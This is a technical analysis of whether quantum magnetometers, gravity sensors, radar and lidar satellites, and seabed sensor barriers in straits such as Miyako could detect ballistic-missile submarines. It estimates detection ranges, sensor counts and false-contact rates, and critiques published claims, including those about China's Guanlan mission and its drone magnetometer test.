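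Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, estimates the magnetic moment of a large SSBN, the measure of its strength as a magnet, at roughly a million ampere-square metres. At a distance of r kilometres, the largest anomaly such a boat can cause is

B = 0.2/r³ nanotesla (nT, billionths of a tesla).

This gives 1.6 nT at 500 metres, 0.2 nT at 1 kilometre and 0.0009 nT at 6 kilometres. The Earth's field near Hawaii is about 35,000 nT, so at 1 kilometre the boat changes it by about one part in 170,000.

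A detector that can pick out a field ten times weaker has only 2.15 times the range, because range grows with the cube root of sensitivity. A thousandfold improvement gives ten times the range. The same rule limits the defender, since removing nine-tenths of a boat's magnetism only roughly halves the distance at which a detector can find it. Navies already demagnetise their submarines, and they could also fit coils that oppose the hull's field. A non-magnetic hull is only a partial solution because, as the Naval Submarine League points out, it does not shield the steel equipment inside.

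### What "quantum" adds to a magnetometer

Three kinds of quantum magnetometer come up most often in claims about submarines:

- A superconducting quantum interference device (SQUID) contains a loop so cold that current flows through it without resistance. A magnetic field through the loop changes how quantum waves in the circuit interfere, which changes a voltage.
- An optically pumped magnetometer uses light to line up the atoms of a gas such as helium. The atoms have energy levels that move apart in proportion to the magnetic field, so the radio frequency that makes them jump between levels gives the field's strength.
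- A coherent population trapping (CPT) magnetometer measures similar energy gaps using two frequencies of light. When the difference between the frequencies matches a gap, the atoms stop absorbing the light.

Quantum magnetometers are already used to hunt submarines. The Canadian company CAE's MAD-XR detector, which the US Navy chose for its anti-submarine helicopters, uses optically pumped helium. Coy puts the noise of this type of sensor at 0.0003 to 0.001 nT for a measurement lasting about a second. A SQUID has noise of around 0.000001 nT but needs extreme cooling. Sensors based on diamond are about as noisy as helium ones, and those based on trapped ions or ultra-cold atoms are noisier. One type of gas sensor is even more sensitive than a SQUID, but it needs magnetic shielding, which would also block the outside field that a submarine detector has to measure.

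CAE claims that the MAD-XR can detect anomalies up to 1,200 metres away. A large SSBN's anomaly at that distance is about 0.12 nT, more than 100 times the sensor's noise. If that noise were the only limit, the MAD-XR could detect the submarine from nearly 6 kilometres away. CAE may have had a smaller submarine in mind, but on the same assumption even one with a tenth of the magnetism would be detectable at 2.7 kilometres, so something other than sensor noise is probably limiting the range.

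### Where the 6-kilometre claim comes from

*Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (Kubiak, 2020) cites an estimate that SQUIDs could detect submarines from 6 kilometres or further. Its source is an August 2017 New Scientist article by David Hambling about a SQUID that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had announced. According to The Washington Times (2017), the academy removed its announcement after the journalist Stephen Chen raised the device's military uses.

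Kubiak treats the Chinese announcement with caution because the measurement conditions are unknown. By the cube law, a range of 6 kilometres is unremarkable for the sensor alone, since the helium detectors already in service are nearly sensitive enough. It is doubtful whether a moving aircraft over a real sea could pick out the 0.0009 nT anomaly at that range. Kubiak adds that even with a range of 100 kilometres, searchers would still need to know roughly where the submarine was. The anomaly at that distance would be about 0.0000002 nT.

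### Noise from the sun, the sea and the aircraft

Solar activity changes the Earth's magnetic field by tens of nanotesla over an ordinary day. Magnetic rocks and shipwrecks cause anomalies too. Salt water conducts electricity, so waves moving through the Earth's field generate currents, which produce magnetic fields. The aircraft's frame, engines and instruments also produce magnetic fields.

A more distant submarine produces a weaker anomaly, which an aircraft also takes longer to fly through. At 100 metres a second, this takes about 20 seconds for a boat 1 kilometre away and about two minutes for one 6 kilometres away. Natural changes in the field tend to be larger over longer periods, so they hide the distant boat more easily.

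Field direction and sensor orientation also cause problems. Most quantum magnetometers measure only the total strength of the field, which hardly changes if the submarine's field is at right angles to the Earth's. A SQUID avoids this by measuring the field in one direction, but tilting it by a thousandth of a degree can change the reading by 0.6 nT, three times the submarine's anomaly at 1 kilometre.

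Coy cites an experiment in which researchers used an airborne SQUID to detect a surface ship. After they corrected for as much noise as they could, random fluctuations of about 0.01 nT remained. A large SSBN's magnetic anomaly falls to that level at 2.7 kilometres. Michal Krelina, who studies military uses of quantum technology, told Army Technology that judging how much quantum magnetometers would help requires simulating the environment in detail as well as the sensor.

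Using several sensors recovers some of the lost range. A gradiometer subtracts the readings of two nearby sensors, which removes disturbances that affect both equally. The subtraction also removes most of a distant submarine's field, and the remaining difference falls with the fourth power of distance. The sensors have to match very closely. *Two-Step Nonlinear Calibration of LTS SQUID-based Full Tensor Magnetic Gradient System*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, lists imbalance and misalignment among the errors that still need correcting.

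An array can also average out noise that differs randomly from one sensor to the next. Averaging the readings of 100 sensors reduces such noise by a factor of ten and so raises the range by a factor of 2.15. Raising the range tenfold would take a million sensors.

Machine learning could help with the aircraft's own noise. *Random forests for detecting weak signals and extracting physical information* (2024) describes neural networks that, combined with a standard model of aircraft noise, extract weak magnetic signals from cockpit measurements made during flight. But *Physics Aware Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that earlier methods, including deep learning, struggled with random noise. Both papers are about navigating by the magnetism of rocks, which, unlike a submarine, stay in place and appear on maps. If learning cut the remaining noise from 0.01 to 0.001 nT, the range would rise from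 2.7 to 5.8 kilometres, about enough to make the 6-kilometre claim true.

### Coy's model of a Columbia-class submarine

In his bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Coy examines whether quantum magnetometers could threaten nuclear deterrence. He models a Columbia-class SSBN as an ellipsoid, 171 metres long and 13 metres wide, with the magnetic properties of a steel shell, and the Earth as a bar magnet. In his main example, the boat is heading north-west near Hawaii at a depth of 150 metres, and a detector flies over the area at 1,000 metres.

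The model includes the magnetism that the Earth's field induces in the hull but mostly ignores the permanent magnetism that steel builds up over time. Coy justifies this by noting that navies remove much of the permanent magnetism and that it is very unlikely to exceed the induced magnetism. The induced magnetism depends on the boat's heading and is strongest when the hull lies along the Earth's field.

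He compares the anomaly with the remaining noise of 0.01 nT for flight paths that pass 1, 2 and 3 kilometres to the side of the boat. With the rounded moment of one million, the largest possible anomalies on these paths are about 0.056, 0.016 and 0.006 nT, so the anomaly falls below the noise somewhere between 2 and 3 kilometres.

Coy also estimates that near-term quantum sensors could achieve a range of about 10 kilometres at most. This assumes no noise from the surroundings and a detector that can pick out 0.0001 nT, roughly the strength of the brain's magnetic fields as measured by hospital SQUIDs. But 10 kilometres is not a physical limit, because the SQUID noise in his own survey is 100 times lower than this threshold, and the same formula then gives 58 kilometres.

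He gives the steel's magnetic susceptibility, a measure of how strongly it responds to a magnetic field, as 0.5, but his results fit that value only in an older system of units. If 0.5 were in modern units, the boat's magnetism would be roughly an eighth as strong and every detection range would be half as long.

Coy concludes that working out what caused a change of less than a nanotesla in the magnetic field has replaced sensitivity as the main problem. He expects quantum sensors to improve detection gradually, without seriously weakening second-strike forces. The noise measurement supports him, but it comes from one experiment, and he leaves signal processing to future work. Removing nearly all the noise would make detection ranges of tens of kilometres possible and greatly weaken his conclusion.

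### The Chinese drone test of April 2025

In April 2025, Wang Xuefeng and colleagues at the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a large defence contractor, published a test of a CPT magnetometer that hung from a drone on a 20-metre cable. The long cable reduced interference from the drone. A second magnetometer corrected errors caused by changes in heading, and software removed the daily variation in the Earth's field. The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025) presented the device as a breakthrough that could change underwater warfare.

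The researchers surveyed an area of 400 by 300 metres off Weihai, in northern China. They compared readings at 34 points where flight lines crossed, and found an error of 2.5 nT before correction and 0.85 nT after. Two independent surveys produced magnetic maps with a correlation of 99.8 per cent.

The test shows that the system can map a small patch of sea repeatedly and get nearly the same result. A reliable map of the background makes it easier for submarine hunters to notice a new object. But the test included no submarine or substitute target, so it did not measure detection range, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

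The system's design sensitivity is 0.008 nT, which would give a range of 2.9 kilometres against a large SSBN. The error in the survey was about 100 times larger, which corresponds to a range of only 620 metres. That figure somewhat understates the device's range, since a submarine hunter could filter out slow errors that matter in a survey, but it is closer to what the team demonstrated.

The team's best argument for the device is that it works in any orientation. Ordinary optically pumped sensors lose signal at certain angles to the Earth's field, which is a particular problem in low latitudes such as the South China Sea. CAE's detector avoids this by using several probes, while the Chinese device needs only one and should be cheaper. But Weihai is far north of the South China Sea, so the trial did not test the device where this advantage should matter most.

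Magnetic surveys by drone also have civilian uses. *Application of Cesium Optical Pump UAV Aeromagnetic System* (Wang and Chang, 2026) describes using a commercial Chinese system to find pipelines near the coast.

### Why a submarine leaves almost no trace in gravity

Gravity sensing appeals to armed forces because, as the Australian Army Research Centre explains, it is passive and nobody can block or jam it. But a submerged submarine displaces its own weight in water, so from a distance the gravity of an 18,000-tonne SSBN is almost the same as that of the seawater it replaces.

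The small remaining effect arises because weight is unevenly distributed inside the boat. Builders put heavy equipment low down to keep the boat upright, which leaves slightly too much mass at the bottom and too little at the top. The effect on gravity falls with the cube of distance, as a magnet's field does.

If the boat's centre of gravity lies 30 centimetres below the centre of the water it displaces, the change in gravity directly above the boat is 2 × G × 18 million kilograms × 0.3 metres / r³, where G is the gravitational constant and r is the distance from the boat in metres. At 100 metres this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, or less than a ten-billionth of normal gravity. A 2-millimetre rise in the surrounding sea level would have a larger effect.

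P. M. Moser of the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation studied the detection of submarines by gravity for the US Navy in 1989. According to Hackaday's *Hunting Submarines Via Gravity Is A Tough Errand* (2026), Moser found that the best instruments of the time might detect a large submarine at tens of metres. Even if the submarine were a bare mass in empty space, the range would be only about 100 metres. Detection at 1 kilometre would require instruments 10,000 to 100,000 times more sensitive.

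An earlier calculation for the navy gave a similar answer. Brown (1983), in *Inversion of Moving-Base Gravity-Gradiometer Data for Geophysical Information*, worked out how quickly gravity changes from place to place near a spherical submarine with a radius of 10 metres and an extra load of 100 tonnes. One eötvös is a change of 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared over one metre. The signal was 11.55 eötvös at the hull, 0.43 with the boat at a depth of 30 metres and 0.012 at 100 metres, which was about the limit of the moving instruments then under development. These figures overstated the signal, because he counted the additional water displaced but not the load that balances it. He concluded that the searcher would have to be practically on top of the boat.

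Quantum gravimeters typically drop a cloud of very cold atoms and use laser pulses to measure how fast it falls. *Three robust temperature-drift compensation strategies for a MEMS gravimeter* (2024) cites a transportable quantum gravimeter that measured gravity to better than a billionth of its normal value. That precision would give a detection range of about 40 metres for the boat in the example above, still within the tens of metres that Moser found. These instruments are harder to use on a moving vehicle, but *Tensor gravity gradiometry with a single-axis atom gradiometer* (2025) cites an announcement of a successful test at sea in 2023.

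In April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built a superconducting gravity sensor about the size of an office cubicle. In Army Recognition's *China works on quantum gravity sensor to detect US nuclear submarines* (2026), Jérôme Brahy gives its sensitivity as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared and says that a submarine's signal falls with the square of distance. That would be true of a bare mass, which the sensor could detect at 1.1 to 3.5 kilometres. Accounting for the submarine's buoyancy reduces the range to about 90 to 190 metres. Brahy also expects short ranges and does not think the sensor is ready for reliable tracking at sea.

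Brahy also writes that mass cannot be concealed, but Kubiak notes that designers could reduce a submarine's gravity signature by distributing its mass more evenly. Putting a gravity sensor on a satellite would not help detect the boat. Kubiak gives the achievable resolution from space as about 100 kilometres, and even 10 kilometres would be far too coarse.

### From detection range to coverage, and where the sensors would help

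The table gives the detection range at different magnetic noise levels and the minimum number of fixed sensors needed to cover 10 million square kilometres, using the area calculation from the section on sonar. It assumes that a detector can pick out an anomaly equal to the noise, which is optimistic.

| Weakest field the detector can pick out | Range against a large SSBN | Minimum number of sensors |
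|---|---|---|
| 0.85 nT, error in the Chinese drone survey | 0.62 km | 8.3 million |
| 0.12 nT, implied by CAE's claimed range | 1.2 km | 2.2 million |
| 0.01 nT, noise left in the airborne SQUID test | 2.7 km | 440,000 |
| 0.0009 nT, needed for the 2017 claim | 6 km | 88,000 |
| 0.000001 nT, a SQUID's own noise | 58 km | 950 |

Even if the 6-kilometre claim is correct, covering the area would take about 88,000 sensors, or 107,000 to leave no gaps. Fixed sensors would also have trouble telling a slow boat from natural changes in the field, because an SSBN at 5 knots would take up to 78 minutes to cross the area one sensor covers.

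Aircraft would gain more from such a range. Flying at 500 kilometres an hour with a sweep width of 12 kilometres, an aircraft would search 6,000 square kilometres an hour. About 70 aircraft constantly in the air could sweep 10 million square kilometres once a day, with a 63 per cent chance of coming within range of any particular boat. With a detection range of 1.2 kilometres, and so a sweep width of 2.4, the same search would take about 350 aircraft. Keeping even 70 in the air would be a huge effort, and would yield only brief contacts.

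Magnetic sensors are much more useful once something else has shown roughly where to look. If sonar has located a contact to within a few kilometres, an aircraft can fly over it to check whether it is a large steel object. This helps identify decoys that imitate only a submarine's sound. To match the magnetism of a large SSBN, a decoy would need about a cubic metre of the strongest permanent magnets, weighing some 7.5 tonnes, or a powerful electric coil.

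These sensors could also guard narrow waters, where the area to cover is small. A line across a strait 60 kilometres wide would need five sensors if each had a range of 6 kilometres, or 25 if each had a range of 1.2 kilometres. Kubiak expects such chokepoints and the approaches to bases to become more dangerous for submarines.

Quantum sensors may also help submarines. A submarine's navigation system becomes less accurate over time, and correcting it with satellite signals means putting an antenna near or above the surface. Kubiak expects quantum navigation sensors to let submarines go longer between corrections. He thinks submarines could be among the first users because they have room for bulky equipment and are quiet and stable enough to run it.

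## Testing claims for detection from aircraft and satellites

Magnetic and gravity sensors have to come within a few kilometres of a submarine to detect it. A satellite can image a strip of sea tens of kilometres wide and cross an ocean in under an hour, so even a weak method of detection from above could matter a lot. Radar waves hardly penetrate seawater, so radar can only detect a submarine's effects on the surface. Laser light can reach deeper, perhaps as far as the hull.

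### What a submerged boat does to the surface

Water speeds up and slows down as it flows around a moving hull, and the changes in pressure slightly alter the height of the surface above. Engineers call this the Bernoulli hump. A simple model treats the boat as a source of water at the bow and a drain at the stern, which makes the change in height about

U²Aa / (πg(a² + h²)^1.5),

where U is the boat's speed, A its cross-section, a half its length, h its depth and g the acceleration of gravity. For a boat 170 metres long and 13 metres wide, moving at 10 metres a second (19 knots) at a depth of 100 metres, this gives 1.6 centimetres. Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, takes the same figure for an Ohio-class boat from a book Stefanick published in 1987.

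The boat also makes Kelvin waves, the V-shaped pattern seen behind ships. The longest have a wavelength of 2πU²/g, where U is the boat's speed and g is gravitational acceleration. The motion of waves this long dies away quickly with depth h, by a factor of exp(−gh/U²), so a deep boat raises correspondingly small waves at the surface.

| Speed and depth | Bernoulli hump | Length of Kelvin waves | Factor by which depth weakens them |
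|---|---|---|---|
| 19 knots, 50 m | 3.8 cm | 64 m | 135 |
| 19 knots, 100 m | 1.6 cm | 64 m | 18,000 |
| 5 knots, 100 m | 1.1 mm | 4 m | no measurable wave left |
| 5 knots, 200 m | 0.2 mm | 4 m | no measurable wave left |

SSBNs patrol slowly and deep, as in the last two rows. Lisman reports that ICESat-2, an American satellite that measures heights with a laser, is accurate to within 2.5 centimetres over ice. A 1-millimetre hump is far smaller than that, and ordinary waves and currents move the surface by much more than a millimetre.

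Two other traces, internal waves and the turbulent wake, are harder to dismiss. The sea usually has warm, light water above colder, denser water. A boat passing through these layers pushes some water up or down, and that water then oscillates, creating internal waves that travel below the surface. The hull and propeller also leave a turbulent wake, which mixes water of different temperatures. Stefanick notes that either disturbance can reach the surface some distance behind the boat, where it may change the temperature, the small currents or the pattern of floating plankton and natural oils.

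These effects depend on how the water is layered that day, so no equally simple formula covers them. But they weaken at low speed, because the energy a boat puts into each metre of its wake grows roughly with the square of its speed. A boat at 5 knots puts in about a fifteenth as much energy per metre as one at 19 knots.

### How radar could detect a wake

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along the flight path of an aircraft or satellite to produce images as sharp as those from a far longer antenna. It works at night and through cloud. In 1978, SAR images from the American satellite Seasat revealed currents and underwater terrain through their effects on the sea surface, which led to fears in the 1980s that radar could also detect submerged submarines.

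Over the sea, a radar's echo comes mainly from small ripples of one particular length. For a radar with a wavelength of 5.7 centimetres looking down at 30 degrees from the vertical, those ripples are also 5.7 centimetres long. A current from an internal wave can bunch them together or smooth them out, leaving bright and dark bands in the image. The method needs some wind to raise the ripples, but a stronger wind roughens the whole surface and hides the bands.

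Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Echo-Level SAR Imaging Simulation of Wakes Excited by a Submerged Body*, simulated everything from the flow of water to the resulting radar image. They used a standard submarine hull shape at 1/24 scale, 4.4 metres long, with its centre only 56 centimetres below the surface. The simulated radar flew at 1,000 metres and could distinguish details 25 centimetres across. In a light breeze of 2 metres a second, the wake was essentially invisible when the model moved at 3 metres a second and visible when it moved at 5.

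To produce the same wave pattern, a full-size hull would have to move √24, or about 4.9, times as fast. The visible case therefore corresponds to a submarine moving at about 48 knots with its centre 13 metres down. The full-size waves would be higher and stand out better in the same breeze, so radar might well find a fast, shallow boat. But the simulation is little evidence that radar could find an SSBN moving at 5 knots and 100 metres down, a depth of nearly eight hull widths instead of about one.

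Two simplifications also make the images look better than real ones. Jia and colleagues treated the water as stationary while the radar built up its picture. Real SAR misplaces moving water by a distance equal to the water's speed towards or away from the radar, multiplied by the time the radar would take to travel a distance equal to its range. That time is about 19 seconds for their aircraft and about 80 for a satellite at 500 kilometres, so water moving towards or away from the radar at half a metre a second would appear about 10 metres out of place from the aircraft and 40 from the satellite. They also imaged the wake only against wind waves. They did not count how often an empty patch of sea would produce a similar pattern.

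An earlier simulation by Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin, which Stefanick quotes, produced similar results. They found that radar could identify a submerged body's wake in the right circumstances, but that the chance fell dramatically if the body was slow or deep, the wind was high, or the radar's distance was large compared with its speed. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could detect slow, deep SSBNs with both a high probability and a low false-alarm rate.

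### Shining a laser through the water

Lidar (light detection and ranging) sends short pulses of laser light and times their reflections. A submarine would reflect light sooner than the water below it, or leave a dark gap where it blocked the light. Blue-green light penetrates seawater best, but it fades exponentially with depth. If it loses 3 per cent of its intensity per metre, a reasonable figure for clear ocean water, about 0.25 per cent survives the round trip to a depth of 100 metres, six parts in a million to 200 metres, and about one part in ten trillion to 500 metres.

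Stefanick works out the power such a system would need on a satellite:

1. One published model suggests that each pulse needs about 1 joule for a detectable amount of light to return from the ocean to space.
2. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second, so it crosses a submarine 10 metres wide in about a seven-hundredth of a second.
3. Distinguishing the boat from the background might take at least three pulses during that time, or about 2,000 pulses a second.
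4. At 1 joule each, the laser has to emit about 2 kilowatts.

For comparison, laser weapons start at about 10 kilowatts. The laser would also draw much more electrical power than it emits as light. Raising the pulse energy would help little. Stefanick puts the limit for eye safety near 5 joules, and under the assumption above, five times the energy adds only 27 metres of depth.

The 2 kilowatts is only enough to scan a single line. If the laser lights a spot 50 metres across, scanning a strip 100 kilometres wide would take 2,000 lines side by side and about 4 megawatts. Firing only one pulse at each spot would reduce this to 280 kilowatts but increase the risk of missing the submarine.

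Cloud is another obstacle, because the satellite gets no reading through thick cloud. According to Stefanick, cloud covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Any object about 10 metres across could also cause a false contact. A defender could imitate or drown out the hull's reflection with a weak light at the surface, because that light would not be dimmed by travelling down through the water and back.

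Passive cameras could look for the glow of disturbed plankton instead. Lisman reports that such a glow in the Strait of Gibraltar led to the sinking of the German submarine U-34 in 1918. The light has to travel through the water only once, so about 5 per cent would reach the surface from a depth of 100 metres. But the camera needs darkness and enough plankton at the boat's depth, and whales and shoals of fish cause the same glow.

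### China's Guanlan mission

Much of the concern about satellite lasers goes back to Guanlan, a proposed Chinese ocean-science satellite. In *Concept Design of the "Guanlan" Science Mission*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) wanted to combine a radar that measures sea level with a blue-green laser emitting more than 1 joule a pulse. They expected it to be a step towards a "transparent ocean", meaning one whose currents, plankton and other marine life could be measured down to the thermocline, the layer where the temperature falls quickly with depth. They do not mention submarines, but they hoped to detect large fish and even follow individual animals from space.

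Others have reported much greater depths. Lisman puts lidar's current limit at 200 metres and cites Guanlan for projections of 500. Bradbury and colleagues repeat an Australian newspaper report that China is developing satellite lasers to pinpoint submarines at up to 500 metres. Chen and colleagues themselves planned a test buoy that would take measurements down to 300 metres, and described that depth as almost twice the usual reach of an ocean lidar.

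A rough calculation shows why detection at 500 metres is implausible. A one-joule pulse of green light contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ photons. Guanlan's telescope, 1.2 metres across and orbiting at 496 kilometres, would collect only about 1.5 in every trillion photons reflected upwards. If a hull filled a third of the laser's spot and reflected 5 per cent of the light, the telescope would receive about 160 photons per pulse from a boat at 100 metres and 0.4 from one at 200. From 500 metres it would receive one photon for every 160 million pulses. Even in exceptionally clear water, where light fades by 2 per cent a metre, it would receive only one for about every 7,500 pulses. These figures ignore losses in the air and at the surface.

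A boat at 100 metres in clear water could therefore be detectable if the laser pointed at it, but Guanlan's laser would rarely do so. Its spot would be only 50 to 80 metres wide, and in the lower orbit the satellite's tracks would be 115 kilometres apart at the equator and repeat every 23 days. Even without cloud, the laser would have at most about a 2 per cent chance, averaged over the globe, of passing directly over a particular SSBN during a 77-day patrol. The mission's more widely quoted revisit times, 5.6 to 8.5 days, apply to the much wider strip that its radar would cover.

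There was no public sign by late 2026 that Guanlan had flown. *Advances in China’s Ocean Satellite Observation System Since 2024* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of satellites, which monitor ocean colour, ocean dynamics and activity at sea. The main addition is a satellite that measures salinity. The preface to *Space Science Activities in China* (2026), a national report by CNCOSPAR, China's committee for international space research, lists recent and planned missions without mentioning Guanlan. In *Performance evaluation of spaceborne oceanographic lidar for optical properties detection* (2026), researchers at institutions including the Ocean University of China, where several of Guanlan's designers worked, were still assessing how well a lidar in orbit would perform. A secret military version could exist, but it would face the same loss of light in water.

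### Frequent passes, false contacts and learned pattern recognition

The best argument for taking satellites seriously is that they cover the ocean more and more often. Stefanick says existing satellites can together revisit most of the ocean every few hours to look for ships, and he expects more frequent passes over the next 20 years. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that China has three radar satellites for ocean surveillance and plans to link satellites in high and low orbits before 2030. Laser instruments are also improving. TranSpread's *Photon-counting lidar transforms ocean observation* (2026) presents single-photon counting as a way to overcome the poor resolution and accuracy of earlier laser missions.

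A radar satellite operating continuously and imaging a strip 50 kilometres wide covers about 30 million square kilometres a day, so it needs about 17 days to cover an area equal to the Earth's surface. The table shows how many satellites would be needed for shorter intervals, how far an SSBN at 5 knots could travel between passes, and how many false contacts would lie within that distance of its starting point if each pass produced one per 10,000 square kilometres.

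| Time between passes | Satellites needed | Area the boat could reach | False contacts in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 days | 3 | 4.9 million km² | 490 |
| 12 hours | 34 | 39,000 km² | 4 |
| 3 hours | 135 | 2,400 km² | 0.2 |

A constellation of 135 satellites would be expensive but feasible. With a pass every three hours, a tracker could link most true contacts correctly if the radar detected the boat on nearly every pass. If it detected the boat only one time in ten, the average gap between detections would be 30 hours, and about 24 false contacts would lie within the distance the boat could have travelled. More satellites can shorten the gaps, but they would not help the radar detect a wake that never reaches the surface.

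Machine learning could help detect faint wakes, because a wake is long. In an image with 5-metre pixels, a program can add up the 400 pixels along a straight 2-kilometre wake and detect a line up to 20 times fainter than it could from one pixel. Kamirul, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modelling of Ship Wakes in S-Band SAR Images*, trained a program to classify surface ships by their wakes, and found that adding simulated images to the real ones notably improved its accuracy. Simulated images might also make up for a shortage of SSBN wakes to train on. But ships, currents and natural internal waves also leave long lines in radar images, and a program can only tell a submarine's wake from these if it differs visibly.

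The submarine's simplest countermeasure is to stay slow and deep. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a captain who has to hurry or come up to communicate can try to do so between passes, though this becomes harder as passes become more frequent. The submarine's side can also jam a radar with noise or feed it false targets. Stefanick cautions that convincing false targets require very accurate knowledge of the radar's position, and finds it hard to predict which side would win such a contest. Jamming suits a bastion better than the open ocean, where a jammer would draw attention to the area around it.

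Radar may be more useful to the defenders of a bastion. Stefanick suggests they could fly it on drones or aircraft over shallow water, where an intruding attack submarine has to stay near the surface and may have to move fast to follow an SSBN by sound. Busy seas are full of ship wakes, so the defenders would still need other sensors to confirm what the radar found.

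## Whether straits and shallow seas become transparent first

A navy that cannot search a whole ocean may still be able to monitor its entrances. The number of sensors needed to cover an area is proportional to the area divided by the square of the detection range. Monitoring a strait takes a number proportional only to its width divided by the range, because every submarine passing through must cross the same line. If each sensor can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean takes at least 127,000 sensors, while monitoring a strait 250 kilometres wide takes 25.

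### Counting sensors across the Miyako Strait

The Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa, is about 250 kilometres wide. Stefanick describes it as the major passage from the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea to the Philippine Sea. The number of sensors needed to cover the strait can be calculated from the Chinese navy's modelled ranges for American sonar there, published in 2021. A sensor with a range of r kilometres covers 2r kilometres of a line across the strait, so the line needs 250/(2r) sensors, rounded up.

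| Sensor listening for a slow Chinese submarine | Range | Sensors across the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship, worst case | 1 km | 125 |
| Array towed by a ship, best case | 6 km | 21 |
| Large seabed array, worst case | 5 km | 25 |
| Large seabed array, worst case when it can pick out tones | 30 km | 5 |
| Large seabed array, best case | 63 km | 2 |

No navy would keep 21 ships towing arrays in one strait, let alone 125, so a permanent barrier has to lie on the seabed. Its designers have to plan for bad conditions, because a submarine captain can wait for a noisy day to cross. In those conditions, the barrier would need about five arrays to detect a submarine that emits audible tones and 25 to detect one that doesn't. A rich state could afford either.

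These numbers are somewhat too low. Since a sonar detects only half of all boats at its stated range, a boat midway between two sensors has a 75 per cent chance of being heard by at least one, if the sensors succeed or fail independently. A second line of sensors would raise this to about 94 per cent, though the real gain would be smaller because a storm affects both lines at once.

Quieter submarines make detection less difficult in a strait than in the open ocean. If a boat is 20 dB quieter than the one in the Chinese model, every detection range falls to a tenth, assuming spherical spreading. The strait then needs ten times as many seabed arrays, for a total of 20 to 250, while an ocean would need 100 times as many.

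A strait also favours small, simple sensors. Halving each sensor's range doubles the number of sensors needed, but each needs only a quarter of the microphones, so the total number of microphones halves. As in the open ocean, this works for seabed sensors only where the water is no deeper than their range.

False alarms are manageable too. At the rate assumed earlier for a large network, 25 sensors would produce three or four a day. But a true contact goes out of date just as quickly in a strait as anywhere else, and if nothing arrives to follow it up within a day, the searchers will have to look for the boat in the open ocean again. A barrier is therefore most useful to a navy with aircraft or attack submarines close by.

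Japan has already made detections of this kind. Takahashi and Dominguez (2021) report that the Japanese defence ministry detected a submerged submarine on 10 September 2021 east of Amami Oshima, an island further up the same chain. The ministry believed the boat was Chinese because a Chinese destroyer was sailing nearby. The ministry may have had acoustic evidence it preferred not to publish, but the reason it gave shows that detecting a submarine near a strait and identifying it are separate problems.

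### What shallow water does to sonar

The Miyako calculation would be less favourable to detection in shallow water, where sound bounces repeatedly between the surface and the seabed and loses energy at each bounce. The loss depends on the waves above and on whether the bottom is mud, sand or rock, so it can differ greatly between neighbouring paths.

Stefanick cites measurements along the edge of the continental shelf east of Hainan, the island where China has its main SSBN base. The loss of sound in transit changed by 20 to 30 dB with small changes in direction. If sound spreads spherically, a sensor that could detect a boat 10 kilometres away in one direction might detect it at only 300 metres to 1 kilometre in another. He says variations like these can reduce passive sonar range by more than decades of submarine quieting have.

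Sonar detection range also varies with the season. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Sonar Detection Range in Luzon Strait*, a Chinese study of the passage between Taiwan and the Philippines, gives ranges of 5 to 8 kilometres where the water is 150 to 2,500 metres deep, and 2 to 5 kilometres where it is deeper. In winter and spring, a layer near the surface can trap sound and extend the range beyond 10 kilometres. If engineers spaced sensors 20 kilometres apart based on the winter range, a summer range of 2 to 5 kilometres would leave between half and four-fifths of the line uncovered.

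Busy coasts are also noisy. According to Stefanick, underwater noise along China's coast has been doubling every decade. Another 20 years at that rate would make the noise four times as intense and halve the range of a passive sonar.

However, shallow water also restricts the submarine. The Yellow Sea is 44 metres deep on average and the Bohai Gulf only 18, while an SSBN's hull is about 13 metres across. A nuclear submarine also has to keep its cooling intakes away from the mud. In such shallow water, it cannot get out of range of a sensor on the bottom by changing depth, so short-range sensors become more useful.

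Magnetic sensors, for example, could lie on the bed of the Yellow Sea, which is nowhere deeper than 140 metres. By the magnetic formula given earlier, a large SSBN passing 140 metres directly above a sensor would change the field there by tens of nanotesla, thousands of times the noise of the helium sensors already in service. With a range of 1.2 kilometres each, about 105 sensors would span 250 kilometres.

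Active sonar is another option, because quieting a submarine does not shorten the sonar's range. Stefanick gives ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a 10-kilohertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. A 250-kilometre line in such water would take 25 to 36 of these sonars. He expects the most cost-effective system over the next 20 years to be fields of multistatic sonars, whose receivers stay silent, perhaps combined with magnetic sensors. A country would have to install, power and protect these fields, which is much easier near its own coast.

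### Which networks are in the water

Three governments are building networks of this kind, and they have got to different stages.

China's most ambitious scheme is the "Transparent Ocean" strategy. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned five-layer network, running from the seabed to space, that would track submarines across the western Pacific. They see an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, in which Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks in real time, as an early demonstration. Sharing tracks quickly is useful, but it doesn't show how often the sensors detect a quiet submarine.

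China already has some surveillance hardware in place. Stefanick quotes a report that says China completed a fibre-optic listening array, connected to the shore, in 2010. He writes that China has also been deploying surveillance systems near Hainan, Qingdao and other important places. Chen's *Chinese scientists build world’s first deep sea radar that detects high-flying aircraft* reports that an acoustic array on the seabed at 1,000 metres tracked an aircraft. This is good evidence that the array works at that depth, but weak evidence that it could detect submarines, which are designed to be as quiet as possible. StrategyPage's *Submarines* describes a cabled scientific observatory along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast, and a military version of the Haiyan underwater glider that carries acoustic and magnetic sensors. The evidence is much stronger for local coverage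 near Chinese bases than for coverage of the western Pacific.

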